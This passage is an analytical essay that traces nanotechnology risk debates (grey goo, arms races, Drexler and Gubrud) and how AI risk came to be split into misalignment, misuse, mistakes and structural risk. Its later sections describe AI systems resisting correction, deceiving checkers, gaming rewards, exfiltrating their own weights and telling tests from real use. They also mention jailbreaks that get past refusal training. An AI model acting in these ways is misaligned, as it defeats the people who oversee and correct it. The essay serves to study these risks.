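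Gubrud expected a race to begin once molecular manufacturing seemed about five years away. A serious national effort would cost billions of dollars. He thought the cost would rise steeply for a country that wanted the technology early, so even a very large budget would buy a lead of only a few years. Countries that could not afford such a programme might not be far behind.

Small groups seemed a more distant threat. In 1991, Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit argued that nerve gas was not difficult to make, yet no terrorist had even made a credible threat to destroy a city with it. They concluded that terrorist use of a more difficult technology should not be a primary concern. Four years later, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. The attack showed that terrorists would use such weapons, but even a rich group with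 its own chemists came nowhere near destroying a city.

The three writers did expect the technical barrier to fall. They thought that as designs for more devices became available, somebody would eventually combine them into a dangerous replicator, perhaps "out of sheer spite". *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a later paper by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, illustrates how this might happen with the example of Stuxnet, a computer virus that was among the most sophisticated of its time. Once other programmers understood how it worked, attackers who could never have written it were able to reuse its methods, so a weapon that only a state can invent may later spread to other attackers.

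After the attacks of September 2001, the movement paid more attention to such groups. The Kurzweil Library's *Nanotechnology*, an essay on the lessons of the attacks, praised the Foresight Guidelines as a start but noted that they "primarily address accidents". It called on Foresight's supporters to begin work on the harder problem of preventing deliberate abuse.

### The pressure to build first and strike first

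Gubrud worried mainly about war between states of roughly equal strength. Drawing on the study of nuclear strategy, he argued that molecular manufacturing would make both arms races and crises unstable. An arms race is unstable if a country can gain a significant advantage by surging ahead of its rival, and a crisis is unstable if the side that moves first gains an advantage in the fighting that follows.

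The arms race would be unstable because manufacturing capacity doubles. Suppose two rivals can each double their stock of manufacturing machines in a time τ, and one starts a time *d* after the other. While both are growing,

leader's machines / follower's machines = 2^(*d*/τ).

Gubrud suggested that the doubling time, τ, might be as short as 15 minutes. A country that started an hour late would then be outnumbered 16 to 1, and one that started three hours late, 4,096 to 1. The leader would stop growing when it ran short of materials or energy, and the follower would then catch up. Because the lead would be enormous but brief, the leader would have a reason to attack while it lasted.

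Replacing replicators with nanofactories does not remove this danger. A nanofactory is safe against accidents because it needs people to supply the chemicals and commands to make another, but a government preparing for war would supply them. Even if the number of nanofactories took a week to double, a country that started a month after its rival would be outnumbered by almost 20 to 1.

Gubrud's fastest timetable is hard to believe. He thought a build-up to the limit of a country's resources might take as little as a day, although he expected early systems to be slower. If molecular manufacturing releases 100 megajoules of heat for each kilogram of product, as Freitas assumed, making a million tonnes of weapons in one day would take more than a million megawatts, about a third of the world's average electricity output. A race lasting months would create the same incentives but leave more time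 for diplomacy.

Crises would be unstable because the opposing forces would be close together. Gubrud expected both sides to fill the oceans and the space around the Earth with small devices. Their sensors would find even missile submarines, whose ability to hide had helped stabilize the Cold War. An attacker could order all its devices to strike at the same instant.

For example, suppose opposing devices in low orbit are ten metres apart and fire projectiles at a kilometre a second. Each shot would arrive in a hundredth of a second, but a warning sent round the orbit at the speed of light would take about seven hundredths of a second to reach the far side of the Earth. By then, the devices there would already have been hit. As a build-up continued and the gaps narrowed, the advantage of striking first would grow.

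Gubrud thought nuclear weapons would remain a powerful deterrent to such rivals until nanotechnology was highly refined. But deep shelters, cheap interceptors and sabotage devices smuggled into enemy territory could in time lead a government to believe that it would survive and win a nuclear war. A threatened country might respond by building hundreds of thousands or even millions of warheads. Gubrud doubted that any state would get far enough ahead to disarm the others, but he thought the fear that one might was the most compelling reason to expect an arms race.

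He also expected economic changes to make matters worse. If every country could manufacture what it needed from local materials, trade would decline, and with it a strong common interest in peace. Countries would also gain the means to exploit the oceans, Antarctica and space, where ownership is uncertain. This part of the argument is much more speculative than the arithmetic of doubling, because it depends on how societies would respond to a new kind of factory.

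Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit shared the fear, calling the prospect of a nanotechnology arms race terrifying, but they were more hopeful about the remedy. Writing as the Cold War ended, they hoped governments would run joint research programmes in which each side could closely inspect the other's work.

### Whether defence could keep up

An arms race would be more dangerous if attackers had the advantage, and the philosopher Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, thought they would, at least at first. He judged a destructive replicator considerably easier to develop than a worldwide system of defences against it. Until those defences existed, the only protection would be to keep the technology from people who would misuse it. This would be difficult, because a nanotechnology programme might not need the rare isotopes or large plants by which inspectors can identify a nuclear weapons programme.

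Bostrom, Phoenix, Drexler, Gubrud and Freitas agreed that abuse was a great danger but disagreed about which weapon made it so. Bostrom was thinking mainly of a malicious person who releases replicators, while Phoenix and Drexler were thinking of weapons that do not replicate. The engineering obstacles to grey goo still matter for Bostrom's attacker, because somebody has to overcome them. Gubrud thought replicating germs would be easy to defend against, which conflicts with Bostrom's view of attack and defence. Freitas was between the two, holding that defences against replicators were feasible but would take significant effort to develop.

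Peterson, Miller and Duettmann considered a possible advantage for defenders. Engineers can probably simulate advanced nanotechnology well before anybody can build it, so they could use the interval to design a defence in the open. All countries would then deploy it together as soon as it could be built. But countries could also use the interval to design weapons, and whoever could build them first might attack at once. Even if no country wanted a war, each might strike for fear that another would. Peterson and colleagues saw "no simple answer" to this problem.

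Monitoring is no easier. Satellites can collect useful evidence about nuclear programmes, but inspectors looking for nanotechnology weapons would have to watch small laboratories whose equipment also has innocent uses. Peterson and colleagues compared the task with policing the illegal drug trade, which survives despite decades of effort. They preferred an automatic system that would reveal information to people only when it detected an agreed sign of danger, but admitted that it would be difficult to build.

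### What Drexler changed, and when

According to a common account, Drexler reversed himself in 2004. When the paper *Safe exponential manufacturing* was published, Rincon (2004) wrote in the BBC article *Nanotech guru turns back on 'goo'* that Drexler had "backed away from his famous claim" about grey goo. On the same day, the Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) presented the paper as an answer to an "overactive fear".

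Drexler called abuse a greater problem than accidents in 1986, in the book that made grey goo famous. He also warned that year that some accidents with replicating assemblers would be too dangerous to risk, but by 1991 he thought a little care would prevent them. Lewis (2009) dates this change to 1988, when Drexler published *A Dialog on Dangers*. The 1991 book ranked the two dangers more plainly: "The chief danger of nanotechnology isn't accidents, but abuse."

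| Date | Source | Runaway replication by accident | Deliberate danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | *Engines of Creation* | A kind of accident that people cannot afford | Theft and abuse of assemblers, and states that use them for power |
| 1991 | *Unbounding the Future* | Avoidable with a little care | An arms race, mass-produced weapons and programmable germs |
| 2003 | Center for Responsible Nanotechnology | No risk at any point | Non-replicating weapons |
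| 2004 | Phoenix and Drexler | Avoidable, because manufacturing needs no self-replicating machines | Weapons that attract military investment |
| Later | Peterson and colleagues | Less worrying than abuse | A first strike by the first country able to build |

Deliberate weapons ranked as the greater danger in both 1986 and 2004, but for different reasons. In 1986, the useful machine people envisioned was an assembler, which was nearly identical to the dangerous machine, so a thief could do great harm with a stolen assembler. By 2004, the envisioned machine was a nanofactory, and the harm would come from what people ordered it to make.

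In a newspaper article that June, *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) explained that he had sketched a worst case in 1986 because he feared the benefits would dazzle readers. Given the chance again, he would have described desktop factories sooner and chosen a less catchy name than "grey goo", and he suggested "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". That name would have defined grey goo as a form of abuse, although the 1986 book had presented it as something that could happen by accident.

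He still did not call grey goo impossible, and told Rincon that it was "well within the realm of physical law". In the newspaper article, he said the main danger was the consequences, "both intended and unintended", of what people choose to do with powerful technologies as they compete for wealth and security. This is broader than the 1991 definition of abuse, which covered only intended harm.

### How others ranked the dangers

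Bostrom ranked the ways in which intelligent life on Earth might suddenly become extinct, roughly from most to least probable. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity might be living, badly programmed superintelligence and a genetically engineered germ. He ranked the accidental release of grey goo sixth. He thought responsible engineering could prevent such an accident, for reasons much like those of Drexler's group, but warned that military use might make that care impossible.

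Bostrom offered the order tentatively, as a basis for discussion. He assigned no probabilities, so readers can't tell how much more likely he thought the first danger was than the sixth. The list includes nanotechnology twice, for deliberate harm and for accidents, but superintelligence only once, for a mistake by its programmers. It has no separate entry for people who use superintelligence to do harm.

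*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported the results of an informal questionnaire that people filled in at a conference in Oxford. The respondents guessed how likely various disasters were before 2100. The table gives their median answers for nanotechnology and the ratio between each pair.

| Deaths before 2100 | Molecular nanotech weapons | Single biggest nanotech accident | Ratio |
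|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million | 25% | 5% | 5 to 1 |
| At least 1 billion | 10% | 1% | 10 to 1 |
| Human extinction | 5% | 0.5% | 10 to 1 |

The respondents therefore thought weapons the greater risk at every level, especially for the largest disasters. Their estimate for extinction was one fifth of their estimate for a million deaths in the case of weapons, and one tenth in the case of accidents. These fractions suggest that they also thought a disaster that killed a million people was more likely to end in extinction if weapons caused it. Doubts about whether anyone will build the technology by 2100 should have little effect on the ratios, because they lower both figures.

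However, one question asked about all the deaths that molecular nanotech weapons would cause, while the other asked only about the single biggest accident, which makes accidents look less dangerous than if respondents had counted them all. The answers are also hard to reconcile, because the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 per cent for nanotech weapons but only 4 per cent for all wars, including civil wars. Respondents may have been thinking of terrorists using the weapons, or they may have been guessing.

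Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and did not state how many people replied. The respondents had all chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophes, and many had probably come across the arguments for putting abuse first. The survey is therefore fair evidence that this ranking had spread beyond Drexler's circle, but it doesn't independently support the ranking, and its factor of ten is unreliable.

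The same questionnaire listed superintelligent AI as a single risk and did not separate accidents from deliberate harm. The median estimate of the chance that it would cause extinction was also 5 per cent.

### Objections to the ranking

Drexler's group had an interest in playing down accidents. The Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology* admits that grey goo had damaged the group's reputation among scientists. Many researchers did not want to be blamed for a danger they considered impossible, and the image of indestructible artificial microbes kept them from taking Drexler's proposal seriously. Treating abuse as the greater danger also shifts blame from a technology's developers to its users.

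Foresight International's *Engines of Creation, Doubleday, New York, 1986*, an early review, makes a related criticism. It accuses Drexler of a "confusion of roles" for treating the technology as inevitable and inviting readers to help guide it, which left little room to ask whether anybody needed something so destabilising.

These are good reasons to check the group's claims, but the ranking itself was poor publicity, since predicting a terrifying arms race does little to reassure the public. People with less at stake reached similar conclusions. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, concludes that the technology would probably make new weapons much easier to develop, and that a very small manufacturing base could produce them quickly and cheaply. It also concludes that somebody would have to design grey goo deliberately, and that it is highly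 uncertain whether anyone could. This support is useful, but outsiders who assess a machine that nobody has built must rely heavily on the people who proposed it.

In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy feared accidents and abuse alike, because a replicator can multiply whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also feared that small groups could gain such power through knowledge alone. He proposed giving up the most dangerous research. Since this would prevent both dangers, he had little need to rank them.

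Ranking deliberate weapons above accidents matters if the research cannot be stopped everywhere. Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit argued that a campaign against nanotechnology would close civilian laboratories first and drive the work into secret military programmes, reducing the risk of an accident in a university but increasing the risk of war. They therefore wanted people to judge any policy first by its effect on the long-term likelihood of serious abuse. Freitas argued similarly that a ban would hold back defensive research by responsible groups and leave their enemies free to continue. Joy had moved some way towards this view by late 2003, when he wanted to "give the good guys a head start".

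Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit's reply depends on the claim that a ban would fail, which they supported by listing the many countries capable of the research and noting that at least seven had already exploded nuclear devices. But far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than could build them, so controls can slow the spread of a technology even when they do not stop it.

The engineering argument also does not fully support the ranking, because showing that people can avoid accidents does not show that they are likely to use nanotechnology as a weapon. Abuse could be the larger danger and still deserve little attention if both dangers were tiny. The case for worrying about abuse has to rest on what governments and armed groups are likely to do.

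The history of nuclear weapons can support either side. By Gubrud's figures, governments made about 125,000 nuclear explosives between 1945 and 1997, which shows that they will build weapons they fear. Yet no government has used one in war since 1945. Gubrud answered that this was partly luck, especially in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that the luck would not last. Even if the chance of war were only 1 per cent each year, it would reach 50 per cent over about 69 years.

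The advocates ranked accidents lower because they assumed developers would take normal care. A government secretly racing a rival might not, so an arms race could make both accidents and abuse more likely.

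## How AI risk was divided into misalignment and misuse

In 1984, two years before *Engines of Creation*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described the unintended side of AI risk in an afterword to Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names*. He warned that people who let a servant choose how to carry out their wishes expose themselves to accidents, and may learn too late that the servant has misread their goals, "perhaps even maliciously". He used "accidents" for both a servant that misunderstands and one that means harm. AI researchers kept using the word about as loosely, and only later separated the two.

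### A design error by people who meant well

Early writers on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, worried mainly that well-meaning builders would get the design wrong. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky set out the design features he thought a benevolent AI would need. He explained the danger in a 2008 chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

In the draft he circulated for comment, Yudkowsky (2006) starts his argument by remarking that few people would deliberately destroy the world, but people might well push a button that caused a catastrophe if they were confident that it did something else. In his scenario, researchers build an AI by piling up algorithms that work, without understanding how the whole system works, and still believe that it will be friendly. He thought the builders' ignorance would not be fatal as long as they were aware of it.

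Yudkowsky described two ways for the design to fail. In a philosophical failure, the builders choose the wrong goal. His example is a programmer who believes that communism will make people happy and programs an AI to bring it about. A capable AI could correct a false belief about what makes people happy, but this programmer has made communism itself the goal, so the AI would continue to pursue it even when the results are bad.

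In a technical failure, the code runs exactly as written but does not do what its programmers think it does. One example is a possibly apocryphal story about a neural network that the US Army wanted for spotting camouflaged tanks. The researchers had 200 photographs, half showing tanks among trees and half showing only trees. They trained the network on 100, and it classified the other 100 perfectly. In the Pentagon's own tests, it did no better than chance. The photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

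Yudkowsky applied the lesson to a proposal by the AI researcher Bill Hibbard, who in 2001 had suggested training machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then making them value human happiness. During development, such a machine could get the signal it was trained to seek only by pleasing people, but a superintelligent version might get far more of it by filling the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that this confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of pursuing them, with a particular kind of neural network. His objection may save the proposal from this exact failure, but it does not answer the more general point that a system can pass every test its builders set and still have learned the wrong thing.

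The Pentagon could return the faulty tank detector to its makers, but Yudkowsky expected that a superintelligent AI could resist attempts to correct it and would probably succeed. The danger he described starts with an error and leads to a conflict with the AI itself.

### From "accident" to "misalignment"

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, presented unintended harm from AI to mainstream machine-learning researchers as a problem of accidents. It defined an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design" of real AI systems. Its running example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because its instructions did not mention vases, or cover up a mess if its reward depended on seeing none. In the same year, Open Philanthropy sorted the risks of advanced AI into misuse and accidents. *The Malicious Use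 of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues, surveyed deliberate misuse, considering how attackers might use AI against computers, against people and property, and in politics.

People disagreed about the word "accident". Its defenders pointed out that it implies no malice. It also puts a self-driving car crash and a runaway superintelligence on one scale, so people who doubt the second can still agree to work on the first. Critics replied that an accident is a departure from how a system normally works, whereas the fear about superintelligence was that it would do enormous harm by working normally. "Misalignment" is a better word for a machine that competently pursues the wrong goal, because it describes a gap between what the system pursues and what its developer intended. By 2014, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky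 had helped to found, were already writing about "aligning" superintelligence with human interests.

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) criticized the division of AI risks into misuse and accidents, which they called "a prevailing approach in the field". They define misuse as the unethical use of AI, most clearly when people act from malice, such as by faking videos for political disruption. They define accident risk as harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes.

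They objected that both terms direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which means examining how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, but on one much-debated account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn defensive decisions into a general war.

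AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to retaliate after an attack. If AI made missiles and submarines much easier to track, a government might fear losing that ability and escalate early in a crisis. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that AI would then have raised the risk of war even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

One way to distinguish misuse and accidents from structural risks is to imagine a change in one agent. A less malicious user could greatly reduce the risk of misuse, and a more careful engineer could greatly reduce the risk of an accident. A structural risk stays about the same no matter which single agent changes.

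What looks like a simple accident can also have a structural cause. After an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

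### Google DeepMind's four areas

In April 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published more exact definitions in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025). They consider only harms severe enough to damage humanity significantly. They group the routes to such harm into four areas by the kind of protection each one needs, which depends largely on who, if anyone, has bad intent. The first three examples in the table come from the paper.

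| Area | Definition | What drives it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user intentionally instructs the AI system to take harmful actions, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | An AI system helps a hacker attack critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary | An AI system gives confident answers that survive human checking, although it knows they are wrong |
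| Mistakes | The AI system produces a short sequence of outputs that directly cause harm, without knowing that they would lead to harm the developer did not intend | The real world is complex | An AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance |
| Structural risks | Harm arises from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it | Incentives, culture and similar forces | In the case Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe, AI makes missiles easier to find, and states come under pressure to escalate first |

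This definition of misuse is narrower than the usual one. Writers on AI policy often use the term for any intentional use of AI to cause harm. For Shah and colleagues, the user must also act against the developer's wishes, so a government that builds an AI weapon and uses it as planned has not misused it.

Their definition of misalignment depends on the word "knowingly", which they interpret very broadly. They include a system that has picked up an "instinctive" bias in training, and one that training has led to sincerely believe that its developers are wrong and that some harmful action is good. A misaligned system need not hide anything, so deception and scheming are only some of the forms that misalignment can take.

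The definition of misalignment is too broad to fit well with the driver in the table. It covers adversaries, but also some systems that are merely wrong in a consistent way. For example, a system with an instinctive bias that it doesn't try to hide does harm, but it does not seem to be trying to defeat anyone's safeguards.

In another respect the definition is narrow, since some researchers use "alignment" for the much larger problem of making many AI systems serve many people whose aims conflict. Shah and colleagues would put most failures of that kind under structural risks.

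A mistake differs from misalignment mainly in what the system knows. If the agent running the power grid knew that the line needed maintenance and overloaded it anyway, against its developer's wishes, the same power cut would be a case of misalignment. Investigators would have to find out what the AI had known, which may be difficult.

Shah and colleagues say the areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", and they decline to call them a categorisation. Misalignment and misuse would occur together, for instance, if a misaligned AI recruited a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. They expect developers can deal with most such mixtures by combining the protections for each area.

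The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the main international survey of the subject, uses three broader categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, and more than 100 experts helped to prepare it. Malicious use covers fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. This is roughly misuse without the condition about the developer's intent.

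Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises malfunctions as cases where AI systems fail or operate outside their intended parameters. The category includes ordinary unreliability, such as invented facts and faulty code, as well as loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Bengio's team therefore combines what Google DeepMind separates into mistakes and misalignment, and keeps the old, broad idea of an accident under a new name. Systemic risks overlap with structural risks, but the examples are effects on society, such as lost jobs and weaker critical thinking, and a harm can count without passing the test of changing one agent.

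### Why AI writers reversed the order

Drexler's group ranked deliberate harm above accidents, while many writers on superintelligence ranked the unintended danger first. Both started from the observation that hardly anybody wants a catastrophe. This was reassuring about replicators, because a machine cannot run wild unless somebody deliberately gives it the abilities to do so. It did not reassure Yudkowsky about AI, which in his view would be dangerous unless somebody deliberately made it safe.

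His reason was the variety of possible minds. Human minds are a tiny fraction of them, and any two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. A nonhuman mind would not care about people unless its builders had worked out how to make it care. It could kill people without hating them, because it might have another use for the atoms in their bodies.

This argument is strong for a mind picked at random, but today's developers train language models on a vast amount of human writing, which presumably brings the models closer to human minds than Yudkowsky's picture suggests. His other worry, about the tank detector, still applies to training.

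Yudkowsky also thought that people might have very little time to correct an error. An AI that can rewrite its own code could use each improvement to find others, which he compared to a nuclear chain reaction. A tiny difference in the AI could change the outcome enormously if it moved *k*, the average number of further improvements that each one sets off, from just below 1 to just above it. If *k* is 0.9994, a single improvement leads to 1/(1 − 0.9994), or about 1,700, improvements in all before the process dies out, whereas if *k* is 1.0006, the process keeps growing for as long as *k* stays above 1.

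Yudkowsky had no measurements of *k*. Shah and colleagues review estimates of a related quantity, the returns to software research, for which the threshold for runaway growth is also 1 if computing power stays fixed. The estimate for computer chess is 0.83, below the threshold. The median estimates for four other fields, including computer vision, are above it, but not by a statistically significant margin. Shah and colleagues conclude that runaway growth is plausible, a much weaker claim than Yudkowsky's opinion that sharp jumps in intelligence were likely.

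If one AI pulled far ahead of the rest, everyone's future would depend on its goals. Careful builders would need to succeed only once, but they would have to do so before anyone else built a careless version. Malice also seems less important in this scenario, because people who cannot reliably choose a superintelligence's goals could not reliably make it pursue harmful ones.

The reversed ranking is therefore a view about very powerful AI, and researchers who deal with nearer systems are more cautious about ranking the two risks. Shah and colleagues prioritize both misuse and misalignment, without placing either above the other, and rank mistakes below them. They argue that when there is no adversary, ordinary safety engineering such as testing can drastically reduce the risk, and that it has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. Developers can also keep AI out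 of situations with extreme stakes, check its actions before they take effect, and release it in stages. Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit had said much the same about accidents with replicators. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their plan because these often need new norms or institutions, which a single developer cannot supply.

Bengio's team does not rank its categories, and it has different kinds of evidence for each. There are documented cases of malicious use, including by criminals and state-associated attackers who use AI in their operations, although nobody has systematic data on how common the harms are. As of December 2025, the evidence on loss of control was more indirect. The team judged that the systems of that time lacked the necessary capabilities, but it also found that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, which makes dangerous abilities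 easier to miss. The stronger documentation of malicious use does not establish that it is the larger danger.

Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett (2021) asked researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely various causes were. Three of the five named scenarios involved AI systems pursuing something unintended, and the other two were war and misuse. The respondents disagreed widely, reported little confidence in their answers and did not agree on which scenario was most likely. If all five were equally likely, the unintended scenarios together would be three times as likely as misuse, but this would partly be because the survey divided them into three and counted misuse as one.

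### Whether the division came from nanotechnology

Some of the same people took part in the debates over nanotechnology risk and AI risk from the beginning. Minsky wrote the foreword to *Engines of Creation*, which applied the same scheme to replicators and thinking machines. Open Philanthropy and Bostrom each studied both technologies.

Yudkowsky worried about nanotechnology before he worried about AI. In 1999, he told the Extropians, an internet mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology, that humanity had at most a 30 per cent chance of survival. He expected a "nanowar" before 2015, perhaps as early as 2003, and wanted to create a superintelligence before it happened. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalled that even after he accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, he still believed for a time that a superintelligent future would be too smart to go wrong.

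By the time he wrote his chapter, Yudkowsky feared both technologies but still wanted AI to come first. He thought a friendly AI could help people deal with nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would supply enormous computing power, which would make AI easier to build but no easier to make friendly. Bostrom had argued for the same order in 2002. Yudkowsky also doubted the nanotechnologists' plan to develop defensive shields before offensive weapons, because defence usually takes more sophistication than attack. He noted that guns came centuries before bulletproof vests.

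The earlier debate clearly influenced what he worried about, but there is much less sign that it influenced how he divided the dangers of AI. The nanotechnology disaster he predicted in 1999 was a war, and the AI disaster he described in 2006 was an error, so he did not carry his ranking of the dangers over from nanotechnology to AI. He also wrote that, as far as he could tell, there were no major works on AI's global risks to cite. Bostrom's 2002 list and the 2008 Oxford questionnaire separated nanotechnology accidents from deliberate harm, but neither divided the dangers of superintelligence that way.

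Peterson and colleagues had the best opportunity to apply the division between accidents and abuse to AI, since they discuss both technologies in one paper and rank abuse above accidents for nanotechnology, but they do not divide the dangers of AI this way. They pair nanotechnology with biotechnology and advanced AI with cyberattacks, and their main concern about AI is that a single system might take over. They propose having many AI systems that keep one another in check, an idea they do take from Drexler's 1986 book.

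Later writers looked to other fields. Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not mention nanotechnology, but they note that people who study AI misuse draw lessons from biotechnology, while those who study accidents turn to machine-learning scientists and engineers. Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security to protect against a misaligned AI, treating the system as an untrusted insider. The link is easy to see where one scheme did grow out of another. Dafoe was also an author of the Google DeepMind paper, and its definition of structural risk repeats the 2019 test of changing a single agent.

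None of these writers says the division between misalignment and misuse came from nanotechnology. They did not need a precedent, because people routinely divide the dangers of cars, drugs and power stations into accidents and deliberate misuse. Drexler may have made this distinction more familiar to the small group that read about both technologies, but writers seldom cite that kind of influence.

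## How closely nanotechnology abuse corresponds to AI misuse

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, cites the nanotechnology debate in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He quotes Bill Joy's warning that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could spawn "whole new classes of accidents and abuses" within reach of small groups, and uses it to introduce the danger that terrorists or disturbed individuals will use AI to kill on a large scale. He discusses AI systems that go wrong by themselves under a separate heading, so he applies Joy's warning only to abuse.

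The warning about abuse carries over to AI more easily than the warning about accidents. A nanofactory would build whatever its instructions specified, and a capable AI model will attempt almost any task someone can describe. In both cases, the danger comes from a person who intends harm and adapts to the safeguards, and the main defence is to limit what that person can get the machine to do.

Amodei reads Joy as arguing that a massacre requires both motive and ability. If one person in a million would kill on a huge scale given the chance, and one in ten thousand has the skill, then 8,000 of the world's eight billion people have the motive. If skill and motive are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.8. Amodei thinks the true number is lower, because somebody who could make a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. An AI model that could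 guide anyone through the work would make skill irrelevant, so all 8,000 would be possible attackers.

Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit set terrorism aside as a concern for as long as nanotechnology remained harder than making nerve gas. The same reasoning does not apply to AI, because AI would give an attacker the necessary skill.

### Limited assemblers and restricted models

Drexler had a two-part plan for letting the public benefit from assemblers without giving everyone the means to make weapons. As Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit describe it, once an experimental device had passed inspection, special-purpose machines called limited assemblers could make it cheaply for anyone who wanted it. These machines could make excellent computers and running shoes, but not more assemblers. Since people could get nearly everything they wanted this way, few would have a reason to break the rules.

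Unapproved devices would stay inside sealed laboratories that release only information. A designer in Texas could use a network to run experiments in a laboratory in Maine, and the laboratory would keep the work strictly confidential.

Most people now use advanced AI much as that designer would use the laboratory. The model runs on the company's computers, and the user sends instructions and receives results. Google DeepMind's defences against misuse largely depend on this arrangement. Shah and colleagues propose training models to refuse harmful requests, watching for people who try to get round the refusals, reserving dangerous abilities for vetted users, and protecting the model's weights from theft. Ideally, developers would remove a dangerous ability altogether.

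| Nanotechnology proposal | Nearest AI measure | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Limited assemblers make only approved products | Training a model to refuse harmful requests | Inspectors check every product first, but a model answers requests that nobody has checked |
| Limited assemblers lack the ability to copy themselves | Removing dangerous knowledge from a model | Engineers leave out a function, but developers must separate a harmful ability from useful ones |
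| Sealed laboratories release only information | Keeping the model on the developer's computers | Information can itself be a model's harmful output |
| Protective nanomachines guard people and ecosystems | Using AI to repair software flaws quickly | Nobody has built the nanomachines, but software repair is already possible |

Refusal training is a weaker safeguard than limiting what an assembler can build. A limited assembler has no machinery for making a weapon, so no request can make it produce one. A model that refuses to help with a weapon may still contain the necessary knowledge, and an attacker can look for a "jailbreak", a way of asking that gets past the refusal. Amodei concedes that people can jailbreak every model. Anthropic therefore runs a second program, called a classifier, that detects and blocks answers related to biological weapons. Classifiers account for close to 5 per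 cent of the cost of running some models, and Amodei worries that companies will drop them to save money.

The sealed laboratory is also a poor guide to AI because its walls stop objects, whereas a would-be poisoner who consults an AI model wants only the answer. The model's operator therefore has to examine what passes in and out. The laboratory in Maine promised its customers not to reveal that information and would have had little need to read it. Shah and colleagues suggest using classifiers, signals from inside the model and human audits. These measures reduce the privacy that the 1991 plan was meant to protect.

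In both plans, restrictions are meant partly to gain time to build defences. In 1991, the hope was for protective machines in the environment and in people's bodies. Shah and colleagues want AI to help repair critical infrastructure before attackers can exploit its flaws. Amodei thinks defenders may be able to keep up with attackers in computer security, but he is less hopeful about biology. A germ spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require people to organise quickly on a large scale.

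### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model is the closest AI equivalent to building a limited assembler. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues wrote that such removal had "so far remained elusive technically" and might damage too many useful abilities. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried a related method on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of about three trillion parameters. Moonshot tried to stop the model from learning so much in the first place, rather than deleting an ability it had already learned.

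Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the material used to train the model. The company made similar cuts to the reinforcement-learning environments, where a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, but kept the model's general coding skills.

The company then measured the effect with a test in which models find and exploit real software flaws in a controlled setting. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives the scores for two other models.

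| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Filtering the data doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. The unfiltered version had gained 57.2 points, and the released version kept 47.7 of them. This is probably because a model that is good at writing and correcting complicated software already has much of what it needs to find flaws in it. A limited assembler avoids this problem because engineers can leave out self-copying without making the machine worse at producing shoes.

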